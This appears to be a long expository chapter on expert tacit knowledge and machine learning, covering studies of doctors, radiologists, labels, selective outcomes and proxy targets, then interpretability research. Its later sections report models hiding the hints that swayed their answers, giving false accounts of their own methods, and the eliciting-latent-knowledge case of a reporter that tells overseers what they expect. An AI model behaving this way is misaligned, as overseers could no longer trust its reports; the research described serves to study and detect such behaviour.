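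The method sorts all the cases into groups of this kind. Within each group, it then predicts the outcome from the expert's opinion alone, by fitting a straight line to past cases. Alur and colleagues proved that the average squared error of this prediction is lower than that of any model in the class by at least

4 × Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)² − 2α

with the covariance measured inside the group. If the expert's opinion has no covariance with the outcome there, the line is flat and the method ignores her.

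The number 4 comes from the variance of the expert's opinion. Without the expert, the natural prediction is the group's average outcome, and no model in the class can reduce the error of that prediction by more than 2α. Fitting a line to the expert's opinion reduces the error by the squared covariance divided by the variance of her opinion. Her opinion is a number between 0 and 1, so that variance is at most 1/4, and the reduction is at least 4 times the squared covariance.

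Suppose an indistinguishable group contains 100 patients, 50 of whom get worse. A nurse picks 50 patients as likely to get worse, and 35 of them do. The covariance is 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the gain is at least 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, less the small term 2α. Predicting a 50% risk for every patient gives an average squared error of 0.25, and using her picks lowers it to 0.21.

The guaranteed gain can be very small. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), Alur, Laine and colleagues returned to the bleeding patients and took as their class all decision trees that put each patient through at most three yes-or-no questions about the nine inputs and the score itself, which gave seven groups. Within some of the groups, the doctors' decisions still added information that was not in the score. But using them hardly changed the prediction for a typical patient, and it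 lowered the average squared error on 724 new patients only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance.

Knowing where the doctors' opinion helps can still be useful. One policy the researchers examined would leave one of the seven groups to the doctors and automate 86% of the decisions. It would admit 54% of the patients who did not need a bed, whereas the doctors admitted 77%. But it would catch 97.4% of the serious cases, while the guidelines expect at least 99%.

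### What radiologists saw in the same X-rays

In the bleeding study, the doctors could talk to the patients, and the score could not use what they heard. The X-ray experiment in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* removes this advantage because the radiologists had only the image that the models were given. If the radiologists did better than the models on some cases, the reason had to be how they read the image.

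The researchers took eight of the leading models from a public competition, all trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, and tested how well they detected atelectasis, the partial or complete collapse of a lung, in 500 other X-rays. They compared the models with three radiologists, using the majority vote of five other radiologists as the correct answer. Over all 500 images, they found no reliable difference between the three radiologists and the models.

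They then looked at the 148 images, nearly 30% of the total, on which all eight models had predicted a collapse. The percentages they report imply that 106 of these patients had one and 42 did not. The models' answers therefore could not separate the two groups, but the radiologists' answers could to some extent. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42, another 20 and the third 8.

All three radiologists beat every model on these images by the researchers' measure, which gives zero to anybody who answers "yes" every time. The advantage nearly disappears in a plain count of correct answers. The radiologist who cleared 18 healthy patients also missed 17 real collapses, so she got 107 answers right, compared with 106 for the models. The value of her opinion depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed collapse. It might be most useful for deciding which of the 148 patients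 should have a further test.

The result is better evidence for tacit skill than the bleeding study, but it has two weaknesses. It compares radiologists with eight particular models, using only their yes-or-no answers, so a better model might find whatever the radiologists saw. The correct answers also came from a vote by other radiologists. If radiologists share a mistaken habit, the mistake will count as correct, and a sceptic could say that the experiment rewarded agreement with colleagues.

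Alur and colleagues found a similar pattern for two of the four other conditions they examined, and had too few cases to decide about the remaining two. They also used data from a separate experiment in which ordinary people looked at photographs of groups, taken just after each group had tried to solve an "escape room" puzzle, and guessed whether the group had succeeded. The best-performing set of volunteers was right 67% of the time, and a model given 33 facts about each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72% of the time. The volunteers' guesses still added information within every set of photographs that the chosen class of models could not tell apart. In this experiment, the guesses were checked against a record of whether each group had succeeded, not against a vote. Volunteers with no training on the task also added information, so doing so did not require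 expertise in it.

### When the model gets new inputs

A result from either method holds only for the inputs the researchers gave the models. The emergency doctors knew more than nine inputs could convey, but this doesn't show that they know more than a language model that reads the whole medical record, including notes in which a doctor may have mentioned the blood thinners. Some systems can now also process a recording of the conversation with the patient. Information that was part of *U* then becomes part of *X*, and researchers have to repeat the test with the larger set of inputs.

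The original ExpertTest would be of little use for this, because no two conversations are alike and the paired cases would be too different. The method using indistinguishable groups works better, but the groups are hard to find when the class of models is very rich. If the class is too simple, the test may credit the expert with something a better model could have extracted from the notes.

The guarantee of a gain also applies when the expert writes free text instead of answering yes or no, provided that a model can turn the text into a risk estimate that simple rescaling would not make much more accurate. For example, a nurse could write "not himself today, no jokes", and the hospital could check whether her notes predict anything within a group of patients whose charts the software cannot tell apart.

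Suppose the hospital also gives the software a recording of every morning's conversation. Its data now includes the missing jokes, and it may learn what they mean. If the new software cannot tell some patients apart but the nurse can still pick out which of them will get worse, she is relying on something else, perhaps the look on a patient's face. If she can't, and the hospital has tested enough cases, the sceptics have a good argument for leaving her opinion out of that prediction. The software would still depend on her for part of its data, because she was the person the man joked with.

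## Do the training data contain what the decision needs?

Besides recording conversations, a hospital can add more patients to its data or find out more about what happened to each one. Adding patients is usually the cheapest option but often helps least. With a million more charts like the man's, the software could estimate the average risk for such a chart very precisely, but it would still have no record of the jokes. Sometimes the data contain plenty of facts about each patient but the recorded outcome is misleading, and extra records then only make the model's mistaken estimates more precise.

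### Knowledge that is spoken, local or new

In *Contextual Judgement in the Age of AI*, Turekian, Gabel and Martin (2026) imagine a student who uses AI to assess a vaccination strategy. The answer is clear and well organised, but it is wrong because it misses local conditions. Anyone who works in the area knows that cold storage for vaccines is unreliable, the electricity comes and goes, and many people distrust the authorities. The model learned from worldwide evidence of how vaccination campaigns usually go, so it recommends a plan that depends on reliable refrigeration.

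Turekian and colleagues blame a lack of contextual judgement, which they think people acquire only through experience. Their example is an illustration, not a test of any model, and it supports a weaker conclusion, that the model lacked a piece of the local knowledge Hayek described. The student did not mention that the power fails most afternoons because he did not know that it mattered. He could easily have written it down, and a model that received this information might well change the plan.

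A search tool can supply much of the local or recent information a decision needs, as long as somebody has written it down. It can't find knowledge that people share only in speech, and Collins thinks experts pass on much of their judgement in conversation.

Employers have begun to record some tacit knowledge. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* describes AI assistants that take notes in online meetings, so a record of how a capable person handles a difficult client can become training data. Ekelhart and colleagues mention that Meta records employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI agents. Video can also capture manual skills. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) cites a surgical robot that learned to stitch from videos of keyhole operations.

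Few researchers seem to have measured how much of the knowledge needed for a decision is in such recordings. Stitching is a favourable case because most of the skill is visible on the film. A recording of a meeting probably leaves out what everybody in the room already knew, because they had no reason to say it. A new employee could ask about that afterwards, and so could a language model if it could tell that something was missing.

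### Knowledge that people hold back

People may also behave differently once they know what a recording is for. Cullen and her co-authors, who ran the experiment on selling survey data that La Nación described, asked about people's main jobs in an earlier version. In early 2025, they recruited 1,039 full-time American workers through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. More than 80% said they had knowledge that their employer's documents did not contain, on subjects such as dealing with clients and managing projects. About 60% kept useful work information in personal messages, and a similar share had some in private conversations with AI systems.

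Each participant watched one of two randomly assigned videos, each about two minutes long. Both showed AI answering customers, filing expense claims and preparing slides. Only one explained that such systems can learn from recordings of people doing the same work. The researchers then asked participants how willing they were to demonstrate their skills on camera, document their work in detail, accept more monitoring, and hand over work-related messages and AI prompts from their private accounts.

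Average unwillingness across these measures was 35% higher among those who had learned where the training data come from. They were also more likely to say they would work more slowly or avoid monitored systems, but that difference could be due to chance.

People do not always do what they say in surveys, so the researchers also asked participants to share actual data. The participants earn money by answering surveys, so their answers are a product of their work. In the 2025 version, nearly everybody let the researchers use that day's answers to train an AI system, and the video lowered the share by only about 3%. A later version with 971 participants offered a $10 bonus for past survey data. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 41% of those who had seen the video about training refused, compared with 25% of the others. The size of the effect evidently depends a good deal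 on what people are asked to give up. Survey answers are also very different from the know-how of a trade, and nobody observed what the participants did at work afterwards.

Cullen and colleagues use a simple model of wage bargaining to explain why a worker might hold back. Suppose a worker produces θ a year, an AI system trained on last year's records could produce α without her, and γ is the share she can win in bargaining. Her wage is then

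wage = γ × (θ − α)

as long as θ is larger than α. If she produces $100,000 and wins half, she earns $50,000 when there is no such system. If the system could produce $60,000 without her, only $40,000 is left to bargain over, and her wage falls to $20,000. By keeping some of her knowledge out of the records this year, she lowers α and protects next year's wage.

She gains less from this if a colleague has already taught the system the same things. For the same reason, Cullen and colleagues argue that letting workers own and sell their own data could leave them worse off, though 70% of the participants who were asked liked the idea. Each person who sells weakens everyone else's bargaining position. In their model, workers do better if they own the data together and bargain as a group.

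When workers hold back, their records contain the routine work but leave out the tricks that make a worker hard to replace, so a model trained on those records learns only the routine work. More monitoring may make this worse, because a nurse who believes the hospital will use her notes to cut nursing jobs has a reason to stop writing "no jokes today". Better pay or a promise about jobs might persuade her to share more than another microphone would pick up. Few workers yet know how companies use such data, so the problem may grow as more find out. Before the video, only 9.5% of participants correctly answered all three questions about the role of human data in AI.

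### Verdicts without the practice behind them

Labels leave out much of what experts know, even when the experts cooperate fully. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) spent eleven months of 2019 in the radiology department of a large American hospital, which they call Urbanside. They followed 23 managers, most of them also practising radiologists, who were evaluating five AI tools for reading medical images. All five tools had impressive published results but disappointed the managers when they tried them.

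If a child is growing unusually slowly or quickly, a radiologist estimates the child's bone age by comparing an X-ray of the hand with an atlas of hands at different ages. One tool did this automatically, giving an age in years and months and marking it normal or abnormal. Its developers reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.989. AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen abnormal case than to a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

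Each label was the average of the ages that three children's radiologists had assigned. Urbanside tested the tool by treating the average of two of its own senior radiologists' readings as the correct answer, and the tool's answers often differed from it. The managers first wondered whether the tool had been trained to different standards, then began to question how good their own standard was. Radiologists use different atlases and methods, even within one hospital, and the same radiologist may read the same hand differently on another day. No further test can settle who is right. One manager admitted that she had no idea how accurate the experts were.

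Radiologists deal with such doubts by looking at other evidence, calling a colleague or discussing the case until they agree. The label records none of this. Suppose three radiologists put a child's bone age at 8 years, 8 years 6 months and 9 years 6 months. The label is their average, 8 years 8 months, the same as if all three had chosen that age. A model trained on it learns the average but cannot learn that the case was hard.

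The labelling for a mammogram (breast X-ray) tool left out another part of radiologists' practice, which is comparing a new image with the patient's earlier ones. The profession regards failing to do this as malpractice. The managers discovered that the radiologists who labelled images for the tool had looked only at the current mammogram, because the developers wanted people and software to have the same information. Lebovitz and colleagues also list biopsy results as the tool's training labels, so it is unclear how much the missing images affected the tool itself and how much they only made radiologists look worse in comparison.

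The study shows in detail what labels leave out, but gives weaker evidence that these omissions caused the poor results. It reports no accuracy figures for the trials. In most of them, the correct answer was the opinion of one or two Urbanside radiologists, so when a tool disagreed, the radiologists might have been wrong. The poor results also had more ordinary explanations. For example, the brain tumour tool, which marked half the patient's scalp in one image, was trained on research-quality scans that were much cleaner than the hospital's.

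The hospital still went ahead with three of the tools, including those for bone age and brain tumours. The managers thought their existing method of measuring tumours was so bad that almost anything would improve on it. When the experts' practice works badly, it matters less that the training data record it incompletely.

More X-rays with the same kind of label would not have given the bone age tool any information about doubt. The developers could have kept each radiologist's answer separately, at no extra cost once the answers were collected. Newer models that can process several images and a patient's notes can also use the earlier mammograms. For cancer, biopsies and years of follow-up provide better labels than opinions do, but they cost much more. No better labels than opinions are available for bone age. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI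 Tools*, the same researchers advise managers to find out where a tool's labels come from before trusting its accuracy.

### Good care that hides a danger

Labels that record patients' outcomes avoid the experts' disagreements, but outcomes depend partly on what the doctors did. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known example. In the mid-1990s, researchers on an American project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One of the project's programs learned rules that people could read, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

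The project's doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They also knew that hospitals admitted pneumonia patients with asthma at once, often straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. The data recorded who had asthma and who survived, but not the treatment, so the program learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

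The rule correctly described the past, but the hospital wanted to know what would happen to patients if it sent them home. If it had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have taken away the care that made the rule true.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of model on 14,199 of the patients, 1,542 of whom had died, using 46 facts about each patient. It learned the same pattern for asthma. It also estimated a lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect the same cause, since these patients may get help earlier. The explanation rests on the doctors' knowledge of how hospitals work, and in the conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they say only that hospitals "probably" admitted most of these patients immediately.

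Data from more patients would have strengthened the association the model had learned between asthma and lower risk. Adding treatment to its inputs would help only if hospitals had treated some asthmatic patients less intensively, because otherwise there would be no one to compare with the patients who received intensive care. Sending asthmatic patients home at random would show how risky asthma is without that care, but it would be unethical. The researchers suggest letting an expert edit the model by hand so that asthma no longer lowers the predicted risk. This works only if the expert can see what the model has learned and already knows that it is wrong.

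A current language model has been trained on a great deal of medical text and would probably answer that asthma is dangerous if somebody asked. That is an advantage over a model that is given only 46 facts about each patient. But if a hospital then trained the language model to use records like these to predict deaths, the training would reward it for predicting a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

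The same data also show the opposite effect, where a doctor's impression reached the model without having to be written down. One of the 46 inputs is a blood test for urea nitrogen, which rises when the kidneys are failing. Most patients have a 0 there, meaning that nobody measured it or somebody assumed it was normal. The model predicts a lower risk for these patients. Caruana and colleagues think this is because doctors do not usually order the test for people who look healthy.

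A model can use such traces only while people keep making the judgements behind them. If the hospital tested everybody, no results would be missing, and the model could no longer infer the doctors' impression from the gaps. On the ward, the doctor ordered a blood test because the nurse was worried. Software could learn that an unexpected blood test is a bad sign, but it would give its warning only after the nurse had already given hers.

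### Outcomes that nobody sees

The pneumonia data at least recorded whether each patient lived. In many decisions, the choice itself determines whether anybody learns the outcome, which researchers call the selective labels problem. An American judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial is in effect predicting whether he will miss court or commit another crime, but the court finds out only if she releases him.

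In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls that as a graduate student he advised a company that made very small loans. The company wanted to know whether software could make better decisions than its loan officers had made on past applications. If the software would have refused a loan that an officer had granted, the company could look up whether the customer had repaid, but it had no repayment record for a loan that the software would have granted and an officer had refused.

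The gap matters more because officers and judges often use both the facts in the file and what D'Amour calls "intangibles", which nobody records. In an invented example, 1,000 defendants have identical files, and the judge releases those whose relatives came to court with them.

| Defendants | Judge's decision | Would miss their trial if released | What the records contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 with relatives in court | Released | 50 | 50 missed their trial |
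| 500 without | Jailed | 200 | No outcome |

The judge knows that the relatives matter, but the records contain only the files and the outcomes for the 500 people she released. A model trained on these records learns that defendants with this kind of file miss their trial 10% of the time. If the court then follows the model and releases all 1,000, 250 will miss their trial instead of the expected 100.

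Someone who had only the records could not discover the mistake. Anywhere from none to all of the 500 people in jail might have missed their trial if released, so the true rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 5% to 55%. The range would be just as wide with a million defendants. Recording whether relatives came to court would show that the model's 10% applies only to defendants with relatives present, but it would not supply the missing outcomes for the others.

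Only a different decision can produce the missing outcomes. A more lenient judge provides some of them by releasing people whom the first judge would have jailed. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that relies on a randomised trial. The judge makes every final decision but sees the software's advice in only half of the cases.

- Without the advice, judges release 500 people, 50 of whom miss their trial and 450 of whom come back.
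- With the advice, judges release 600 people, 70 of whom miss their trial and 530 of whom come back.

The advice has led to 20 more missed trials. Because the defendants were divided at random, each half contains about the same number of people who would return for trial if released. Judges with the advice released 80 more of these people, so they jailed about 80 fewer of them. The court can therefore compare both kinds of mistake without knowing what any jailed person would have done. If it considers jailing someone needlessly half as bad as a missed trial, the advice has reduced the total harm by the equivalent of 20 missed trials (20 − 0.5 × 80 = −20).

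The court can learn from the trial whether judges decide better with the software, but not how well the software would do on its own. The software would release some people whom the judges in both halves jailed, and how those people would have behaved if released is unknown. D'Amour shows that combining the two halves narrows the range of possible answers more than comparing the software with either half alone, but does not reduce it to a single answer.

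### A target that stands in for something else

Sometimes the data contain an outcome for everybody, but it is the wrong one for the decision. American health systems use software to find patients with complicated illnesses who would benefit from extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined one widely used program that predicted how much a patient's care would cost, which the health systems used as a measure of how ill the patient was. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

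The program looked accurate by some measures because sicker patients usually cost more to treat. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. The program learned from the low bills that such patients needed little help. A doctor seeing one of them could have recognized that the patient was sick despite having had few appointments. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

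*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that giving a model more facts about each patient can make it worse when the target it predicts stands in for something else. Most engineers would expect the extra facts to improve the model, or at least not make it worse.

In an invented example, two patients each cost $5,000 last year. One lives next to a hospital and goes there even for minor illnesses. The other lives two hours away and goes only when he is seriously ill, so he is probably the sicker of the two. But the patient who lives nearby will probably cost more next year, perhaps $6,000 compared with $4,000. A model that uses only last year's bills predicts $5,000 for both. If the hospital adds distance to the data, the model predicts the costs correctly, but ranking patients by predicted cost then gives the healthier one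 priority for extra help.

In general, let *Y* be the outcome that matters (illness), *Y*′ the one in the data (cost), *X* the inputs a model already has and *Z* a further input. Suppose that among cases with the same *X*, *Y*′ tends to rise with *Z* while *Y* tends to fall, or the other way round. A model trained to predict *Y*′ will then predict *Y* with a smaller average squared error if it leaves *Z* out. The proof assumes that the model's prediction changes linearly with *Z*. If *Y*′ differs from *Y* only by random noise, more inputs do help, as is usually expected.

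This rule is hard to use because checking it requires some knowledge of *Y*, and people use a substitute mainly because they don't have *Y*. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also studied 25,918 people arrested for serious crimes, and asked whether a model trained to predict new arrests should use the amount of policing where the earlier arrest took place as an input. The answer depends on how many crimes people in each area commit without being caught. Those crimes aren't recorded, so the researchers had to simulate them under various assumptions.

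The health systems were in a better position, because their patients' records contained signs of uncontrolled illness that could have served as a target. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* describes choosing a convenient substitute as a source of bias in many fields. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that whoever publishes a health dataset explain who chose the labels and how, and point out any that stand in for something else. Such a warning gives a buyer a reason to ask for a different label, though it does not supply the missing outcome.

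Language models can take in far more about each patient than the older programs could. Cullen and colleagues mention NYUTron, a model that a New York hospital group trained on ten years of its doctors' and nurses' notes. But if such a model is trained to predict a patient's future bills, it may also learn from the notes how far away the patient lives.

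## Can a model say what it has learned?

A hospital would want to know whether its model had learned this. If it were a language model, the hospital could ask it, but the answer would help only if it depended on what the model had learned. Language models can write a plausible explanation of almost anything, including themselves, because their training data contain many examples of people explaining what they do. Researchers have therefore started comparing models' explanations with what happens inside the models.

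### Davies's three conditions

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed that a neural network has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule isn't written anywhere in it but some mechanism inside it carries out the rule. Cyc, by contrast, has explicit knowledge of its rules, because people wrote them down and the program looks them up. To have tacit knowledge, a network also needs to do more than behave as if it followed a rule. A program that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs might fit the rules "pointed ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat" equally well, so its behavior alone doesn't show whether it has tacit knowledge of either.

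*What Do Large Language Models Know?* explains his conditions with an imaginary network that completes sentences about sights in Paris and Berlin.

- Semantic description: the inputs and outputs must mean something, as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "Paris" do.
- Causal systematicity: a single mechanism must produce all the answers that depend on the same fact. A network that had memorised each sentence about the Eiffel Tower separately would fail this condition, even if it always answered correctly.
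- Syntactic structure: inputs about the same thing must share some property that sends them all to that mechanism. (This has nothing to do with grammar.)

Davies thought that neural networks failed the condition of syntactic structure. A network represents a word as a pattern of numbers, and the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". If the patterns have no part in common, nothing ensures that the same mechanism handles both. Budding replies that the patterns only need to be similar for the same mechanism to handle them, and language models give similar patterns to words with similar meanings.

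Her main evidence is an experiment by Meng and colleagues, who changed weights in an early language model, GPT-J, to alter single facts. After they changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, for example, the model usually gave the new location even when they reworded the question, and most unrelated facts stayed the same. If the model had memorised separate sentences, the edit would have changed its answer to only one wording of the question. But some edits failed to carry over to other wordings or disturbed other facts, and a later study found that editing other places in the network worked about as well. The experiment therefore doesn't establish where the model kept the fact. In her 2025 thesis, *What do language models know when they know language?*, Budding still calls the evidence preliminary.

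Knowledge that meets Davies's conditions can still be stated. GPT-J, for example, could output the Eiffel Tower's location. The knowledge is tacit because people have to experiment on the network to find the mechanism behind the answer. Budding also considers mechanisms that nobody could describe even in principle, which brings back the ambiguity in Polanyi's sentence between "cannot tell now" and "cannot tell ever".

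### How a model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, that the model described wrongly. The model's internal activity is hard to read, so they trained a second network to imitate part of it using features, which are units that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced which features influenced the answer to 36 + 59.

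1. Some features estimate the size of the answer. They treat the sum as something near 36 plus something near 60, and arrive at about 92.
2. At the same time, other features deal only with the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
3. The model combines the two results. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers had traced a different one. They attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. Training adjusted its weights until its sums came out right, but it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, so nothing forced the explanation to match the method. Surgeons who teach a procedure they perform automatically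 have a similar problem.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic exercises. In one case, the model had to predict the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1995, and the same feature helped to produce the final 5. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The same mechanism therefore operated in very different contexts, as causal systematicity requires. The model seems to have had tacit knowledge of a rule for last digits, but its account of how it used the rule was false.

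Other models add in other ways. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by manipulating the helix. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a component that adds 6 and 8 by computing, in parallel, the sum's remainders when divided by 2, 5, 10 and so on.

One false explanation shows that a model can misdescribe its method, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues also got useful results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published came from these successes. In one of them, the model correctly explained an important part of how it reached its answer. The researchers described a woman thirty weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. The model answered "visual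 disturbances" and explained that the case suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia had been active before it answered, although the word was not in the question. When the researchers suppressed them, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite, which would point to a problem with the bile ducts or gallbladder.

### Does written reasoning give the real reasons?

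Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This seems more trustworthy than an explanation given afterwards, because the model can use what it has written to reach the answer. To test whether the reasoning can be trusted, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning includes the hint as a reason for the answer.

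In Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. Young (2026) repeated the test in *Lie to Me* on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and was only weakly related to their size.

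These percentages depend heavily on the hints used and on how acknowledgments are counted. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's version of the test, nearly twice its earlier score, perhaps because his hints were more explicit. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own previous answer. They acknowledged the professor's opinion 97.3% of the time when any mention of it counted, but 53.9% when an AI judge assessed whether the reasoning relied on it.

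Readers who see only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in its reasoning 93% of the time and never in an answer. A hospital would therefore be more likely to catch a bad influence if it kept the model's reasoning as well as its advice.

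Reporting a hint is also easy, because the hint is in the prompt and the model could copy it out. If the model learned from ten years of notes that patients from distant villages have low bills, it has no sentence stating this to copy. The researchers planted the hint, so they know what to look for, but a hospital would not know which influences to check for.

### Looking for injected thoughts

A model would need some access to its own internal activity to describe an influence of that kind. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested for such access by changing a model's activity and checking whether the model could detect the change. Lindsey recorded the activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) when a model read "Tell me about dust", and subtracted the average for other words. The difference roughly represents the concept of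 dust. He then added this difference to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. A detection counted only if the model reported the injection before writing the word, so it could not have guessed from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to find one. Some of its failures were odd, such as when it denied noticing anything after an injection of "ocean" but added that the ocean remained calm.

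Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large models with public weights. The models could often tell that something was unusual but not what it was, and they tended to guess common, concrete things such as an apple. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models were detecting injections. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but included a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had seemed to pass Lindsey's test often called these trials injections too. The models could not reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart even when "the text was manipulated" was a possible answer, so they may have been reacting to anything unusual.

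Information can also be present in a model's activations without appearing in its answers. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave a model nine sentences, altered its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. They also trained a probe, a simple formula for predicting the answer directly from the activations. They could do this at different stages of training because the developers of the model, OLMo 3, publish versions saved during training.

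| Stage of training | Probe finds the altered sentence | Model names it |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time (one in nine), so early in training the model could not report anything about a change that the probe found almost every time. But the probe's success does not mean that the model "knew" the answer in any strong sense, because the change leaves traces in later activations whatever the weights are. Even with random weights, before any training, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. The finished model's score fell to 37.7% when the researchers made the change a few layers later.

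*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why models fail to report information they carry. In three families of models, one small group of components affects whether the model reports a change, and another helps select the location it names. When the researchers reset the first group, the models often answered that nothing had happened, even though the second group still carried the location.

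The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether models know anything about themselves that an outsider could not work out. In one study, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) found that Claude can report on and reason with a small set of its internal representations, while much more processing happens automatically. If other models work the same way, what a model can say about itself may depend on whether the relevant knowledge is in that small set.

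### Why training a model to report may not work

An obvious response is to train models to give better reports. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* and found that ordinary training taught models to rely on signals that merely correlated with the internal state they were supposed to report. For example, a model that is usually confident about short questions might learn to report high confidence whenever a question is short. Reports became more accurate, especially on unfamiliar data, when the researchers altered the internal state during training and rewarded the model for reporting the altered value.

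That works only if the trainers know the right value. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the harder case in 2021 and called it the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on the diamond through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that people still see a diamond. The system may still have represented the theft internally, because it predicts everything that happens in the vault.

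Suppose the owners train a reporter, an extra part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They label 1,000 past cases with what they believe happened, but a thief fooled them in 10 of these cases. Training could produce either of two reporters.

- A direct translator puts what the system has represented into words. It tells the truth every time, so it agrees with 990 of the labels.
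- A human simulator works out what a person watching the camera would believe. It agrees with all 1,000.

Training favours the human simulator, which is useless in exactly the cases where the owners need help. The owners could remove the 10 bad labels only if they knew which ones they were. Even if they removed them, both reporters would agree with all the remaining labels, and training might still produce the human simulator if that was easier to learn. Christiano and his co-authors considered many remedies and described a way each could fail.

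A hospital would face the same problem if it trained a model to explain its warnings by having doctors grade the explanations. Suppose the model had learned a sign of infection that no doctor knew about. The model would learn to mention a slight fever instead of that sign, because the fever would look like the right explanation to the doctors and the sign would look wrong.

### A search without labels

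In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that avoids human labels altogether, called contrast-consistent search. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The researchers take a question, such as "Is clindamycin an antibiotic?", and give the model one version that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No". They record the activations for both and adjust them so that the words "Yes" and "No" themselves give nothing away. A probe then turns each set of activations into a probability that the version is true, *p*(yes) and *p*(no). Training looks for the probe with the lowest average value of

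loss = [*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + [min(*p*(yes), *p*(no))]²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that gave 0.5 for everything would also meet that condition, so the right-hand term penalises uncertain answers. If *p*(yes) is 0.9 and *p*(no) is 0.2, the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The loss is zero when the probe gives 1 to one version and 0 to the other, whichever way round they are. Somebody therefore still has to work out whether a high number means "true" or "false".

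Burns and colleagues found that the method answered questions somewhat more accurately, on average, than the models did when asked directly. The main objection is that other features can be as consistent as truth. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues randomly added the word "banana" to some questions and "shed" to others, and the probe often learned to detect which word had been added.

A more serious difficulty is that a probe may find what people believe. Doctors once thought that stress caused most stomach ulcers. A doctor of that time would have answered yes to "Does stress cause most ulcers?" and rejected the opposite answer, so a probe that had found "what doctors believe" would have a loss of zero. Such a probe would be another human simulator. Testing for consistency can rule out inconsistent answers, but it can't distinguish what a model has learned about ulcers from what it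 has learned about doctors' beliefs.
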